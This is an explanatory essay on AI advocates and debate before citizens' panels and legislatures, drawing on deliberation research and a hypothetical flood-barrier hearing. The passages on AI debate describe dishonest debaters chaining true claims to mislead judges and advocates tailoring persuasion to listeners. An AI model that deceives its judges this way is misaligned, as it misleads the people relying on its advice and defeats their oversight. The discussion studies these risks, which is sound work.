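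*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the team also designed to protect the junior. Juniors would send their objections privately to the AI system, which would reword them and post them as its own. The seniors wouldn't know that anyone in the group disagreed, so the junior should feel safer. In a government, an engineer could use such a system to question the minister's favourite barrier without risking a promotion.

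*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the idea on 96 people in 24 groups, which found the opposite effect. Juniors who could send messages through the AI system rated their psychological safety at 3.17 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for juniors in ordinary discussions. They were also less satisfied and felt they had less influence. The juniors had watched the seniors dismiss their arguments and couldn't step in to defend them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

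Groups in which the AI system only made its own counterarguments again scored higher on satisfaction. The juniors' scores match those of the 2025 study so closely that these appear to be the same twelve groups, so this doesn't count as a replication. Across the whole study, the final decision followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

### Whether an AI advocate escapes the old failures

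An AI advocate has no career to lose, so it avoids the pressure that silenced Humphrey and will argue against a minister's plan as readily the tenth time as the first. But its vendor has business to lose, because a ministry that tires of objections can buy a more agreeable model. The ministry can also change the model's instructions. Either change would attract less attention than replacing a vice-president, and nobody outside the ministry may notice.

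Ball's failure seems likely to recur with AI advocates, perhaps in a worse form. Officials could ignore Ball, but he could have resigned or taken his case to Congress or the newspapers, which gave them some reason to answer him. An AI advocate can do none of this, and few people would want it to. Because it loses nothing by dissenting, its dissent puts little pressure on anyone. The seniors who ignored the AI system in the Korean experiment lost nothing by doing so.

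It is less clear whether an AI advocate can count as sincere. A moderator who has asked for the model's own answer beforehand can tell members if it really objects to the plan, which by the calculation above would make its objection more informative. But in the experiments by Nemeth and colleagues, people discounted a devil's advocate even when they knew she believed her case, so members might discount the model too. If the moderator instead lets models speak only when they disagree, there may be no dissent on questions where they share a mistake. Researchers haven't yet compared assigned dissent with real disagreement from AI systems on questions with known answers.

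Human dissenters also bring knowledge that isn't in the documents. The engineer who doubts the damage estimate may have seen a similar barrier fail. An AI advocate that has only the 200-page analysis lacks this knowledge, but the trial by Córdova and colleagues suggests that it can prompt people to share what they know. When the AI system wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without it. An AI dissenter may therefore be most useful when the officials and their staff already have the missing information between them but nobody has asked for it.

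## Citizens' panels as judges of competing testimony

Officials could ask a citizens' panel to judge an AI debate instead of judging it themselves. A citizens' panel is a group of people, usually chosen by lot, who hear testimony and reach a judgment together. People often call a panel of a dozen or two a citizens' jury, and one of about a hundred a citizens' assembly.

Panel members spend several days on nothing but the flood barrier, while legislators on a committee might give it an afternoon between other votes. Panel members also do not face re-election. Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020) note in *Experts and evidence in deliberation* that people picked by lot tend to have less of a stake in the topic than those who turn up to an open meeting, and are often more open-minded.

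In the Danish experiments, ordinary citizens resisted correction less than politicians did when asked to justify how they read the evidence, though citizens are not naturally better at reading it. If this holds more widely, the advantage of citizens as judges is that an opposing adviser can correct them more easily.

Panel members may also know things that committee members don't. If one adult in ten has worked in construction, a panel of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one who has, and that person might know why flood gates jam.

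### The Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review

The closest working model is in Oregon, where citizens can petition to put a proposed law, called an initiative, on the ballot. The state legislature set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 to help voters judge these proposals. *Empowering Voters through Better Information* (Gastil, Knobloch and Richards, 2015) evaluated the first nine panels, including trials in Colorado and Arizona. For each panel, the non-profit organisation Healthy Democracy brought together 19 to 24 registered voters for four or five days to consider one ballot measure. The voters were picked at random but balanced by age, party and other traits.

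In 2014 a review went roughly like this:

1. Members learn about the procedure and the measure. They get a list of claims, mostly written by the advocates for and against it, and look for claims that conflict.
2. They turn these points of conflict into questions for the advocates.
3. Advocates from both sides answer together in three sessions, on why the measure is on the ballot, what it contains and what it would do. Members can ask more questions as they go.
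4. Members pick the claims they find strongest and most reliable as "Key Findings", then write the best arguments for and against.

Oregon prints the panel's one-page Citizens' Statement in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter. Most statements also give the panel's vote.

Gastil and colleagues could compare several versions of the procedure because Healthy Democracy kept changing it. In 2010 and 2012 the advocates could not reply to each other directly. From 2014 they appeared together and challenged each other's claims on the spot, which the evaluators think helped members weigh those claims. The organisers also began assigning members at random to write the arguments for or against, instead of having them write for the side they meant to vote for. With random assignment, members seemed to think more about what voters needed to know and less about beating the other group.

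The organisers mostly dropped neutral background witnesses in 2014, and this change probably did harm too. In the first panels, these witnesses had confirmed or debunked the advocates' claims and sometimes told members that nobody could predict an effect with any precision. The share of members who said they had definitely learned enough to decide well fell from 90% in 2010 to 79% in 2012 and 71% in 2014. The subjects were also harder in 2014, so the missing witnesses may explain only part of the fall. A neutral witness who can say that nobody knows is still worth having in an AI debate, where each advocate has a reason to sound certain.

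Letting the advocates draft the claims saved the members from editing sentences as a group of twenty, which had been slow and frustrating. But it gave the advocates more say over the final page, and the members had little time to add their own findings. The members also voted on claims before editing them, so an important claim could drop out because of a statistical error or slanted wording that they could have fixed in a minute.

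### How accurate the panels were

The evaluators checked every sentence of the nine statements against the text of the measure, the evidence given to the panel and public records. On average, 98% of the sentences in a statement were free of error, and five of the nine had no problems.

Most of the mistakes were about what the law said. One panel told voters that the state lottery would get 25 cents of every dollar of revenue from private casinos. The measure gave the state 25% of the revenue and the lottery 80% of the state's share, so the lottery would get 20 cents. The least accurate statement, at 91.3%, was about a 2014 Oregon measure to label genetically modified food. Its panel wrongly wrote that the measure required labels on unmodified food, and listed an opinion ("we should label them") as a finding. This panel also had the most confused procedure, with organisers changing the agenda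 as they went and members having to stay late to finish.

This is a good record on questions whose answers someone can look up, but it is much weaker evidence about forecasts. In 2010, for example, a panel wrote that a medical marijuana measure would make the drug more available. Voters rejected the measure, so nobody can check the prediction.

The panels' votes are even harder to assess. In 2014 two panels, one in Oregon and one in Colorado, considered similar measures on labelling genetically modified food. Some of the same advocates appeared before both and hardly changed their presentations. Oregon's panel voted 11 to 9 against labels and Colorado's voted 11 to 9 in favour.

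Small panels will often split this way by chance. Suppose 60% of a state's voters would favour labels after hearing all the evidence. About one in eight random panels of 20 people would still have a majority against labels. With 350 people per panel, fewer than one in ten thousand would. A legislature should probably treat an 11–9 vote as a tie and read the findings instead. Gastil and colleagues likewise think the content of the Oregon statement matters more than the narrow vote.

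### What voters learned from the statements

Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews in five states, with 10,872 registered voters. All the voters judged true-or-false claims about the measure, some after reading the Citizens' Statement. Those who hadn't read it got 44% right, and reading it added about ten percentage points.

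Voters also learned more from the statement than from the official voter guide, though the gap was smaller. Those who read only the statement got 50% right, against 44% for those who read only the guide. Democrats and Republicans gained about equally. Readers learned a measurable amount in all of the 13 reviews except the first, on mandatory prison sentences. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to test individually, readers did significantly better on 33 and significantly worse on three. After a correction for the number of tests, 21 of the gains and none of the losses remained significant.

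These experiments tested claims that appeared in the statements, so they show that voters absorb what a panel tells them, but not whether the panel was right. If a skilful advocate had persuaded the panel to include a false claim, voters would presumably have absorbed that too.

The gains also differed slightly by ethnicity. Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics*, found that the share of confident correct answers rose by about ten points among white readers and seven among Hispanic readers. They suggest, but couldn't test, that members of small minorities may doubt that a panel of about 20, with perhaps one or two people from their group, considered their concerns.

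A legislature could use such a statement for its own members, few of whom would sit through a four-day debate between AI advisers. Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that people who lack information do better following the judgment of similar people who have studied the question than following their party. Legislators may be less free to do this than voters, but they would at least learn from a page of findings what the two advisers had failed to settle.

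### Who chooses the witnesses

Roberts and colleagues studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland and compared them with nine other cases on energy and the environment. They consider it best for panel members to choose the witnesses and worst for the body that commissioned the panel to choose them. Most organisers settled for something in between.

| Panel | Citizens | Who chose the witnesses |
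|---|---|---|
| Wind farms, Scotland, 2013–14 | 47 in three juries | An oversight board |
| Nuclear fuel, South Australia, 2016, first jury | 50 | The jurors, from a list of 85 people |
| Nuclear fuel, South Australia, 2016, second jury | 350 | The jurors, from a list of 200, including 40 they had added |
| Energy, New South Wales, 2012 | 54 in each of two juries | The organisers for the first day, the jurors for the second |
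| Climate change, England, 2007 | 152 | The organisers, who arranged no opposing argument |

Panel members who choose experts too early may not know what they need to hear, and may pick people who agree with them. Denmark's consensus conferences, which began in 1987, dealt with this by giving about 15 citizens two weekends of preparation. The citizens then wrote the questions and had a say in which experts would answer them. Before the citizens presented their report, the experts could correct its factual errors but not its opinions. A check like that would have caught Oregon's error about the 25 cents.

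Larger assemblies have left the choice of speakers mostly to specialists. In Ireland's assembly on abortion in 2016 and 2017, an expert advisory group helped select the speakers for 99 citizens, who also heard from 17 campaigning groups. Expert leads helped plan the evidence for the 108 members of Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned for 2020. The assembly separated speakers who covered the range of views from those who argued for their own views. It divided the members into three groups for much of the detail, so no member heard all the testimony. *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (2022) says there is no detailed and transparent account of how experts are chosen, or of how organisers appoint the people who oversee them.

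The choice of witnesses may depend simply on who is free on a Saturday. The Scottish organisers approached 25 people to get seven witnesses, and one of the seven was a member of the oversight board because they could find nobody else. None of the seven was a woman. AI advocates would be much easier to recruit, and a panel could call a new one overnight if a question came up that neither side had covered. That makes the Australian arrangement, in which the moderator chooses the first two advocates and the members decide whom to hear next, attractive for an AI debate.

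### How members weighed what they heard

Each Scottish jury heard one neutral witness, two in favour of wind farms and two against. Witnesses spoke for 10 to 15 minutes and then took questions for about 20. Two of the three sessions were debates between opponents. Witnesses' delivery and how well they answered questions affected how far jurors believed them. But researchers watching the juries saw that jurors mostly asked about facts and looked for the reasons behind the disagreements. Nobody varied the order or manner of the testimony between juries, so the study can't show how much either changed opinions.

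Jurors found the neutral witness helpful, but they and the other witnesses questioned his neutrality, and one complained that "there's nobody to cross-examine him". An AI system that a moderator introduces as neutral would face the same suspicion, and should answer questions from both advocates.

All seven witnesses disliked the debate format. Most thought it too simple for a subject with more than two sides, and several would have preferred a conversation or something like a class. Four doubted that jurors could learn much in the time, but most witnesses left after their own session and saw little of what jurors did with the evidence. The witnesses were sure that their own evidence was sound and their opponents' was not, and some did make claims they couldn't support. None sent in slides beforehand when the organisers asked.

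Human advocates also struggled to present their evidence at the right level. In both Oregon and Scotland, they tended to address members either as a general audience, with too little detail, or as fellow experts, with too much jargon. After a few days, members know more than a general audience but less than experts. An AI advocate could adjust its explanation to each question, probably better than a campaigner who gives the same talk everywhere, but the same skill would let it tailor its persuasion too.

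Disagreement between witnesses may be less harmful in a citizens' panel than it was among mock jurors, who often came to distrust both experts. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people discuss an issue after hearing experts. Roberts and colleagues cite work on these polls in which members who saw experts disagree felt freer to examine the issue for themselves. They also cite research in which the information provided had the greatest influence on members' opinions. If so, choosing the advocates well matters more than running a good discussion afterwards. That would fit the AI debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, in which discussion made people more confident but no more accurate.

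### AI systems inside panels

The trial closest to AI testimony took place in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. For *The Empty Chair* (2025), Fulay and Roy built a tool that transcribes a discussion live and generates comments from the viewpoint of people who are affected but absent. Students and facilitators reported that it started new discussions and raised views they hadn't considered, but they found some of its comments too general and worried that people would rely on it instead of trying to understand others for themselves. These are users' impressions, and the trial didn't measure whether the tool made the students' judgments more accurate.

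For a flood panel, such a tool could be used to represent tenants in the streets behind the barrier, or fishermen who couldn't take four days off, but its account of their views would be a guess. Roberts and colleagues found that panels rarely hear from people with direct experience, and at least half of the Scottish witnesses wanted the juries to hear from some. Inviting one real tenant would be better, and no harder than finding an expert.

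Researchers have tested AI summaries on a larger scale, but outside panels. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations* (2025) gathered 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had another 4,500 people rate summaries of them. Each rater gave an opinion, then scored a summary on how well it represented that opinion, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of it as a basis for policy. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model draft statements for groups in Britain to agree on. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But a statement that everyone likes may be false, so neither test shows that a panel could rely on an AI summary of disputed evidence.

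*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues for keeping AI in supporting roles, such as translation, summaries and moderation, that don't require it to reach conclusions for the participants. An AI debate before a panel would formally respect that limit, since the citizens would decide. But the two AI advocates would supply most of what the citizens know about the question, which is a larger role than any of these systems has played so far.

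### Organisers, missing answers and ignored advice

Whoever runs a panel can steer it by choosing witnesses, wording tasks and allotting time. Oregon's evaluators reply that at the end of each review, nearly all members were satisfied that the staff had been neutral, and none gave a low rating. That is reassuring about how the staff treated members, but members can't notice when a witness has been left out. Letting the campaigns send their own advocates and publishing the testimony are better safeguards. Two of the projects that Roberts and colleagues examined streamed their sessions live, so outside experts could catch false claims while there was still time to correct them.

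Panels also depend on their funders. According to a background paper from the Oregon Legislature, a review commission had no permanent staff or state funding and relied on Healthy Democracy to raise its money. The Democracy Fund, a foundation, helped pay for the 2014 expansion and supported its evaluation. A ministry that pays for a panel on its own flood barrier would have a more direct interest in the result.

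Most verdicts can't be checked against a known right answer, so some researchers assess how people reach them. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, a Danish study, measured whether people's opinions were consistent with one another and stayed stable from recruitment to a month after the event. Such tests can expose muddled judgment, but a panel that two advocates have misled could still be consistent. A tougher test would show two separate panels the same debate, as happened roughly by accident with food labels. Panels that vote differently on whether to build the barrier may just have different values, but if their findings differ on how high the water will rise, at least one of them has misjudged the evidence.

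Governments can also ignore a panel. France's Citizens' Climate Convention had 150 members, who worked from October 2019 to June 2020 on ways to cut emissions. *The Impacts of Democratic Innovations* reports that the government then picked the proposals it liked, contrary to what the president had announced, and argues that French governments hold such exercises only if the results aren't binding. The book contrasts this with Ireland, where the law and the political system gave the citizens' work more standing. Ireland's assembly recommended allowing abortion, a parliamentary committee took up its report, and in 2018 two thirds of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban.

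One remedy is to seat politicians among the citizens, as Ireland did in its 2012 to 2014 constitutional convention of 66 citizens and 33 politicians. *Citizen Participation in Sustainable Urban Development* notes that this helps each group understand the other's concerns, but that politicians may dominate because arguing is part of their job and they know the subject better. For an AI debate, the committee could watch the same sessions and write its own findings before reading the panel's.

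Oregon avoids the problem by sending the statement directly to the voters, who make the decision. But in 2014, only 36% of them read one before voting. The arrangement also works only when there is a measure to vote on. A column in News From The States (2026) reports that in 2026, for the first time in sixty years, no initiative qualified for the state's ballot.

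## Who sets the question and the options

Oregon's panels consider a measure that its sponsors have already written. Members can warn voters about a flaw in it, but they can't put a better measure on the ballot. A committee that hears an AI debate is in a similar position whenever someone else sets the question. Even if the members answer correctly, the town may still get the wrong flood defences if the question left out a better option.

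### Three versions of the flood question

Suppose the barrier would cost 100 million and prevent 150 million of damage over fifty years. The town could instead spend 60 million to buy the 400 houses most at risk and help their owners move, which would prevent 130 million of damage.

If the moderator asks whether to build the barrier or keep the existing defences, building should win, because the barrier comes out 50 million ahead. The opposing advocate may point out that relocating the houses is better still, but that doesn't make the existing defences better than the barrier. If the question is whether to build the barrier or relocate the houses, relocation should win, because it comes out 70 million ahead. If the moderator asks how best to spend 100 million, an advocate could propose relocating the houses and spending the remaining 40 million on a clinic, which might be better than the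 barrier or relocation alone.

The evidence that matters changes too. In the first debate, the answer depends almost entirely on the storm forecast, since the barrier would no more than break even if storms did a third less damage than expected. In the second, the same forecast error wouldn't change the answer, because milder storms make both plans less valuable. Relocation stays ahead unless storms do more than twice the expected damage, so members would learn more from evidence on house prices and on how many owners would refuse to move. In the third, members would need to know how many patients the clinic would treat and decide how much a patient's health matters compared with a dry house.

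### What control of the question allows

Someone has to word the question, list the options, assign the advocates and decide what counts as evidence. One moderator may do all four tasks, but each gives a different kind of power.

The wording of a question can change which values seem to be at stake. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers* (Helming and Marsh, June 2026) gives the example of an official who asks a chatbot for the best way to reduce traffic congestion. The chatbot takes "best" to mean most efficient and recommends charging drivers. When the official asks how to reduce congestion while limiting costs for poorer commuters, it recommends more public transport. Both answers are defensible, but an official who asked only the first question might not notice that the chatbot had chosen which value to prioritize.

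The political scientist William Riker studied how politicians win by changing the choice people face, without changing anyone's mind. In one of his cases, from 1970, Senator Warren Magnuson wanted to stop the US military from shipping nerve gas from Okinawa to the Pacific Northwest. He argued that the shipment threatened the Senate's constitutional role in treaties, which gave senators who had no strong objection to the gas a reason to vote with him.

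Such changes of wording affect politicians too. In 2018 Lior Sheffer and colleagues gave elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel the same kinds of decision tasks as ordinary citizens. The framing of a choice strongly affected the politicians' willingness to take risks, and they stuck to an option presented as the status quo more than the citizens did. A moderator could therefore help the barrier's opponents just by calling the old sea wall "current policy". Members vote on the moderator's wording even if the advocates use their own in the debate.

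Control of the options is more powerful when there are more than two. Suppose a committee has three equal groups with these preferences:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Barrier | Relocation | Do nothing |
| B | Relocation | Do nothing | Barrier |
| C | Do nothing | Barrier | Relocation |

Two groups out of three prefer the barrier to relocation, two prefer relocation to doing nothing, and two prefer doing nothing to the barrier. If the chair holds a debate and vote on two options, then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Riker thought such cycles made majority decisions easy to manipulate. In 2003 the political theorist Gerry Mackie re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that most of them didn't contain a cycle. Even if cycles are rare, the chair can change the outcome without one by leaving an option off the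 list.

Whoever assigns the positions can leave an option without an advocate, or give it a weak one. This is a particular problem when neither of the assigned answers is any good. Barnes and colleagues told the judges of their physics debates to assume that one debater was honest, and to accept any claim on which both agreed. They admitted that the assumption might not hold. If the advocates for two rival barrier designs both assume that the houses must stay where they are, a committee that follows this rule will accept that too.

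Limits on what evidence advocates may use can decide a debate even when every figure is accurate. In February 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed the basis for its climate rules, along with the vehicle standards that relied on it. President Trump said the repeal would save over $1.3 trillion. Guillén and Chemnick (2026), in *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*, report that the agency's analysis also projected almost $1.5 trillion in costs, including fuel, repairs and insurance. Assuming lower fuel prices could turn the net cost into a net saving of $250 billion, and counting only the first two and a half years of fuel purchases raised the saving to almost $800 billion. The main comparison also left out any harm from climate change or pollution. A moderator who told both advocates to use one of these methods would largely have decided who won.

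### True claims that mislead together

Barnes and colleagues saw debaters take control of the framing. A dishonest debater would often break a physics problem down in the wrong way, then make claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this argument than when they presented their own case. The team therefore had both debaters present their cases at the same time.

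The later rules made misleading arguments harder to answer, because the opponent had to pick a single claim to dispute. Suppose the barrier's advocate says that a five-metre surge would flood 400 houses, that the barrier would hold it back, and that no other plan would keep every house dry where it stands. Together, these claims suggest that the barrier is the best plan. If all three are true, the advocate for relocation will lose by disputing any one of them.

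Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to each round: which answer is better, given everything the debaters have said in that round? The advocate for relocation can choose to debate that question and argue that people could be just as safe in houses somewhere else.

Asking which answer is better also helps with claims that are neither clearly true nor false. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald." France has no king, so a plain "yes" or "no" would mislead, but a judge can still prefer an answer that points out there is no king.

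Cross-examination can stop a debater from switching between two meanings of its own words, as with "the iceberg" in the physics debates. But it can't settle what the question means, because neither debater wrote it. Barnes and Christiano suggested leaving that to a "question-definer", a person who explains the wording without seeing the debate or knowing the answer. While preparing a dishonest argument, their team had sometimes discovered that the question was unclear and that there was a reasonable case for the supposedly wrong answer. A ministry could look for such problems before the hearing by having an AI model argue for each answer.

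These remedies work less well for policy. A physics puzzle usually has an intended meaning, but members may disagree about whether "protecting the town" includes people who would have to leave it. A question-definer who settles this has made a political decision. Asking which answer is better doesn't help if both answers are poor. It also makes the judge weigh a whole round of argument instead of one narrow claim, which is harder for a non-expert.

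### How citizens' assemblies get their questions

Governments and parliaments usually write an assembly's remit, the question it has to answer. The committees behind Climate Assembly UK asked how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Members could compare ways to get there, but their remit didn't include whether 2050 was the right date. France's prime minister asked the country's climate convention for measures to cut emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". This request set both the target and a value for members to consider alongside it.

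A narrow remit can be set in good faith. Britain's parliament had already put the 2050 target into law, and the citizens taking part could hardly have reopened every earlier decision in a few weekends. But a narrow remit limits what their answer shows, so a government that reports that citizens support its plan should also say whether they could have rejected it.

A few words in a question can let people reject every option. South Australia asked its second nuclear jury, which had 350 members, under what circumstances, "if any", the state could store other countries' nuclear waste. Two thirds of the jurors said there were none. Without "if any", they would have had to reject the question itself to give that answer.

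Ireland's constitutional convention of 2012 to 2014 had more freedom. The government set eight topics but let the convention recommend other changes, and the convention added reform of the Dáil and economic, social and cultural rights. A committee could reserve part of its time for a question its own members choose. The members would probably need to hear some of the evidence first, or they might not know what the moderator had left out.

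### The climate working group of 2025

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, controlled both the question and the choice of advocates. He picked five scientists, known as the Climate Working Group, to review the effects of greenhouse gases. In his foreword to their report, he called them "a diverse team of independent experts" and invited public comment in the name of open debate (quoted in Curry, 2025, by one of the five).

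The EPA drew heavily on the report when it proposed in July 2025 to repeal its endangerment finding, the 2009 conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, which allowed it to regulate them. According to emails described in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026), an Energy Department official had told the group that its "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding. One member hoped to provide enough "reasonable scientific doubt". Another remarked that the report hardly discussed health or welfare, although the finding is about both.

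The Union was suing the government and chose these emails from more than 68,000 pages, so the emails may show the group at its worst. Travis Fisher, who helped organise the work, defended it as "by design an apolitical process" in E&E News' *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*. But the choice of members can bias a process even without daily interference. The Environmental Defense Fund (2025), the Union's fellow plaintiff, alleged that Wright had chosen all five members for their scepticism about climate science. If so, the group resembled Team B, the 1976 panel whose members already believed that the CIA underestimated the Soviet threat.

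In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires an official who sets up an advisory committee to give it a fair balance of viewpoints and keep its meetings and records open. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs' Brief on Remedies* (2026) explains that the official's agency must also write down which viewpoints a balanced committee needs and search widely for people who hold them. A moderator could do the same before choosing AI advocates.

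The government first argued that the group was exempt because it had only exchanged facts or information with an official. Judge William Young rejected this in September 2025, and by December the government no longer contested the claims against the Energy Department. According to the reporter Lisa Friedman, Young said in his January 2026 ruling that the department did not deny failing to assemble a balance of viewpoints.

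The plaintiffs also wanted the court to remove the report from the department's website. Instead, the court declared that releasing the records had remedied the harm of withholding them, and dismissed the EPA from the case, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. Wright had already disbanded the group the previous September. Because of the law, the public could see how he had chosen one side, but only after the EPA had used the report in its proposal.

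By then, more than 85 scientists had published a rebuttal, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, had concluded that the evidence of harm had grown stronger since 2009. Guillén and Chemnick report that the EPA's final repeal in February 2026 no longer relied on the group's work. The agency called the repeal "a matter of statutory interpretation" and argued mainly that the Clean Air Act doesn't cover greenhouse gases.

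Opposition seems to have worked as supporters of debate would hope, since a disputed scientific case was dropped. Yet the repeal went ahead on the question of whether the act covers these gases, which is a real legal issue that the EPA was entitled to raise. A legislature that had spent those months judging a debate about the science could have reached the right verdict and found that the decision no longer depended on it.

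### Who would hold the power under each remedy

One remedy is to let the advocates propose a different question. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes how American policy debaters can already argue about the framing and the criteria the judge should use. In reply, Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who now studies AI debate, warned that debaters in the most competitive formats often don't debate the announced topic at all. An advocate that is losing on the barrier would also have a reason to change the subject.

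The moderator could reduce this temptation by asking the vendors' models to propose questions before assigning sides, and letting the committee members vote on the proposals. This works only if the proposals include the missing option. Helming and Marsh warn that chatbots tend to give different users the same few standard framings, so two models might both overlook relocation.

A "both are wrong" verdict gives the power to the judges instead, because members could reject two bad barrier designs without pretending to prefer one. But neither advocate gains by showing that both designs are bad, so the hearing would need a third advocate that wins if the members reject both. Members could also use the verdict to avoid a hard decision. If the town keeps its old sea wall whenever they do, the verdict benefits the people who wanted no change.

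Opposition parties could share control of the wording. The British House of Commons sets aside 20 days in each session for subjects that opposition parties choose, though the government can propose an amendment that replaces most of their motion. If every party in a committee had to agree on the question, each would have a veto, and they might settle on something too vague to debate. It seems better to let each party add one option that the others can't remove. Even then, the parties might leave out an option they all dislike. Relocation is a likely example, since they want the votes of the people who own those 400 houses.

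The last remedy is to hold separate rounds for facts and values. Advocates would first debate how much damage each plan would prevent, and members would then decide which plan they wanted. This stops an advocate from hiding a value choice inside a forecast, but it gives power to whoever sorts the questions into rounds. The number of owners who would refuse to move belongs in the round on facts and whether the town should force them belongs in the round on values, but the discount rate belongs partly in each. Whether the town may legally force them might need its own round, or the government could raise that question after the debate about the facts has ended, as the EPA did.

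Letting each party add an option and then separating facts from values would divide the power most widely, because no single office would control both the list of options and the verdict, but it would also take the most time. For smaller decisions, Helming and Marsh suggest a quicker safeguard, in which officials write down whose interests are at stake and the main trade-offs before they consult a chatbot, and mark anything they add afterwards. A committee that kept such a record for the flood barrier could at least see whether anyone had considered moving the houses, and who had removed that option.

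## Designs for debates before legislatures and ministers

Holding separate rounds for facts and values is an old idea. In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution in which scientists would argue about the facts behind a political decision and other scientists would judge the arguments. Journalists later called it the "science court".

### Why nobody set up the science court

*Science Court* (Jurs 2010) explains that Kantrowitz distrusted ordinary scientific advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and weren't accountable to the public. He wanted to separate the scientific questions from the political ones, keep the judges apart from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination. The judges could come from neighbouring fields, so they would understand the argument but be less likely to have taken sides.

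A task force under President Ford, chaired by Kantrowitz, worked out the details in 1976. Interested groups would apply to argue each side, and the court would choose among them much as an agency chooses contractors. Its opinion would list the statements nobody contested, its findings on the contested ones, and the points on which it had no basis for a finding.

By January 1977, 28 scientific organisations had backed the plan, but critics weren't persuaded. Barry Casper argued that choosing which facts matter is already a value judgment. Richard Talbott pointed out that anyone able to follow a technical dispute has probably formed firm views on it. Others feared that an official verdict would cause scientists with minority views to lose their funding.

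The plan came closest to a full test in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. The governor suggested a science court in 1977, but a mediator never got the two sides to agree to one. The farmers saw the court as a ploy to give power to unelected experts, according to *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (Levie, 2024). President Carter had endorsed the principle before taking office, but his administration let the plan lapse. Kantrowitz concluded that neither politicians nor their scientific advisers wanted an institution they might not be able to control.

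He had told Physics Today (1976) that the first case would need two sides that both wanted to be heard. The farmers had little reason to want a hearing, since a finding that the line was safe wouldn't have settled whether it should cross their land. AI advocates can't refuse to take part, but the people who live behind a flood barrier can still reject a verdict if the debate addressed a question they didn't ask.

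### Citizens, dissents and several AI advisers

The political theorist Zeynep Pamuk has revived the idea of the science court. In her version, described in the Undark interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), scientists still argue opposing sides and question each other, but randomly chosen citizens replace the scientific judges. The citizens consider facts and values together and choose between two policies.

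*Judging the Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a court where citizens would petition for a hearing and argue one side with some public money, while the court's staff recruited scientists to argue the other. The government could ignore the jury's recommendation. Pamuk accepts this weakness because she doesn't want a small random group to take power from the rest of the public.

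Pamuk also wants expert committees to publish dissenting opinions, as the US Supreme Court does. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* (Pamuk 2022) uses the example of masks. In early 2020 senior American health officials all told the public that masks didn't work, although scientists disagreed about the evidence. When the officials reversed their advice in April, many people ignored it. A published dissent would have given the public reason to think the advice might change. Pamuk doesn't claim to know how many infections this would have prevented.

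Špecián proposes that AI systems replace human experts as advisers to an assembly, while the members still deliberate and vote. Each member would question the AI advisers alone before hearing what colleagues think. Špecián expects the members' remaining errors to be mostly random, so that they cancel out in the vote. The errors won't cancel out if all the members consult the same model and it, for example, overstates storm damage, because they will then share that error.

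Špecián also suggests sending each question to several models through one interface, which would report where they agree and summarise any dissent. Since agreement between models is weak evidence, the dissents would probably be more useful. For advice that is accurate but leaves out important facts, he suggests having the models debate.

*OmouAI* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, September 2026) gives the official a more active part. The user enters a policy claim and chooses AI characters to argue about it, such as an affected resident, an expert or a devil's advocate. The system gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1 and calculates a score for the claim. Under one available formula, a claim starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6 with a supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an opposing one of 0.6. If the official adds an objection of strength 0.5, the score falls back to 0.5.

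The system guarantees that a user's argument always moves the score in the direction the user intends. That makes the result easy to challenge, but it also lets an official keep adding arguments until the result matches her view. Vasileiou and colleagues intend the system to support argument and want experts to evaluate its output before anyone relies on it. They report no trial with officials.

### The flood barrier from start to finish

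None of these proposals sets out a complete hearing with AI advocates, but a committee could combine parts of them. Suppose nine members have six weeks to decide about the flood barrier. As before, the barrier would cost 100 million and prevent 150 million of damage, according to the analysis. Each party has added an option to the list. One of these is relocation, which would cost 60 million and prevent 130 million of damage. The members have chosen the discount rate themselves.

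The committee first asks one AI system for the most serious fault it can find in the analysis. If the system found nothing important, the members could stop there, since a single critique gave AI judges most of the benefit of a full debate. In this case, it reports that the storm records stop in 1990. The system that wrote the analysis replies that this hardly matters, and the members can't tell which system is right. The moderator therefore arranges a debate on whether the barrier would prevent at least 100 million of damage.

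The moderator chooses the advocates by giving several models old analyses with known faults and picking the two that find the most, provided they come from different vendors and don't share an underlying model. The models must also be able to keep up an argument. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), AI agents debated draft constitutions, and two of the six model families couldn't sustain an opposing role. Alternatively, interested parties could bring their own advocates, as Kantrowitz and Pamuk both proposed. That makes sense for human experts, who may be hard to recruit, but with AI systems the richer party could pay for a better model or more computing time.

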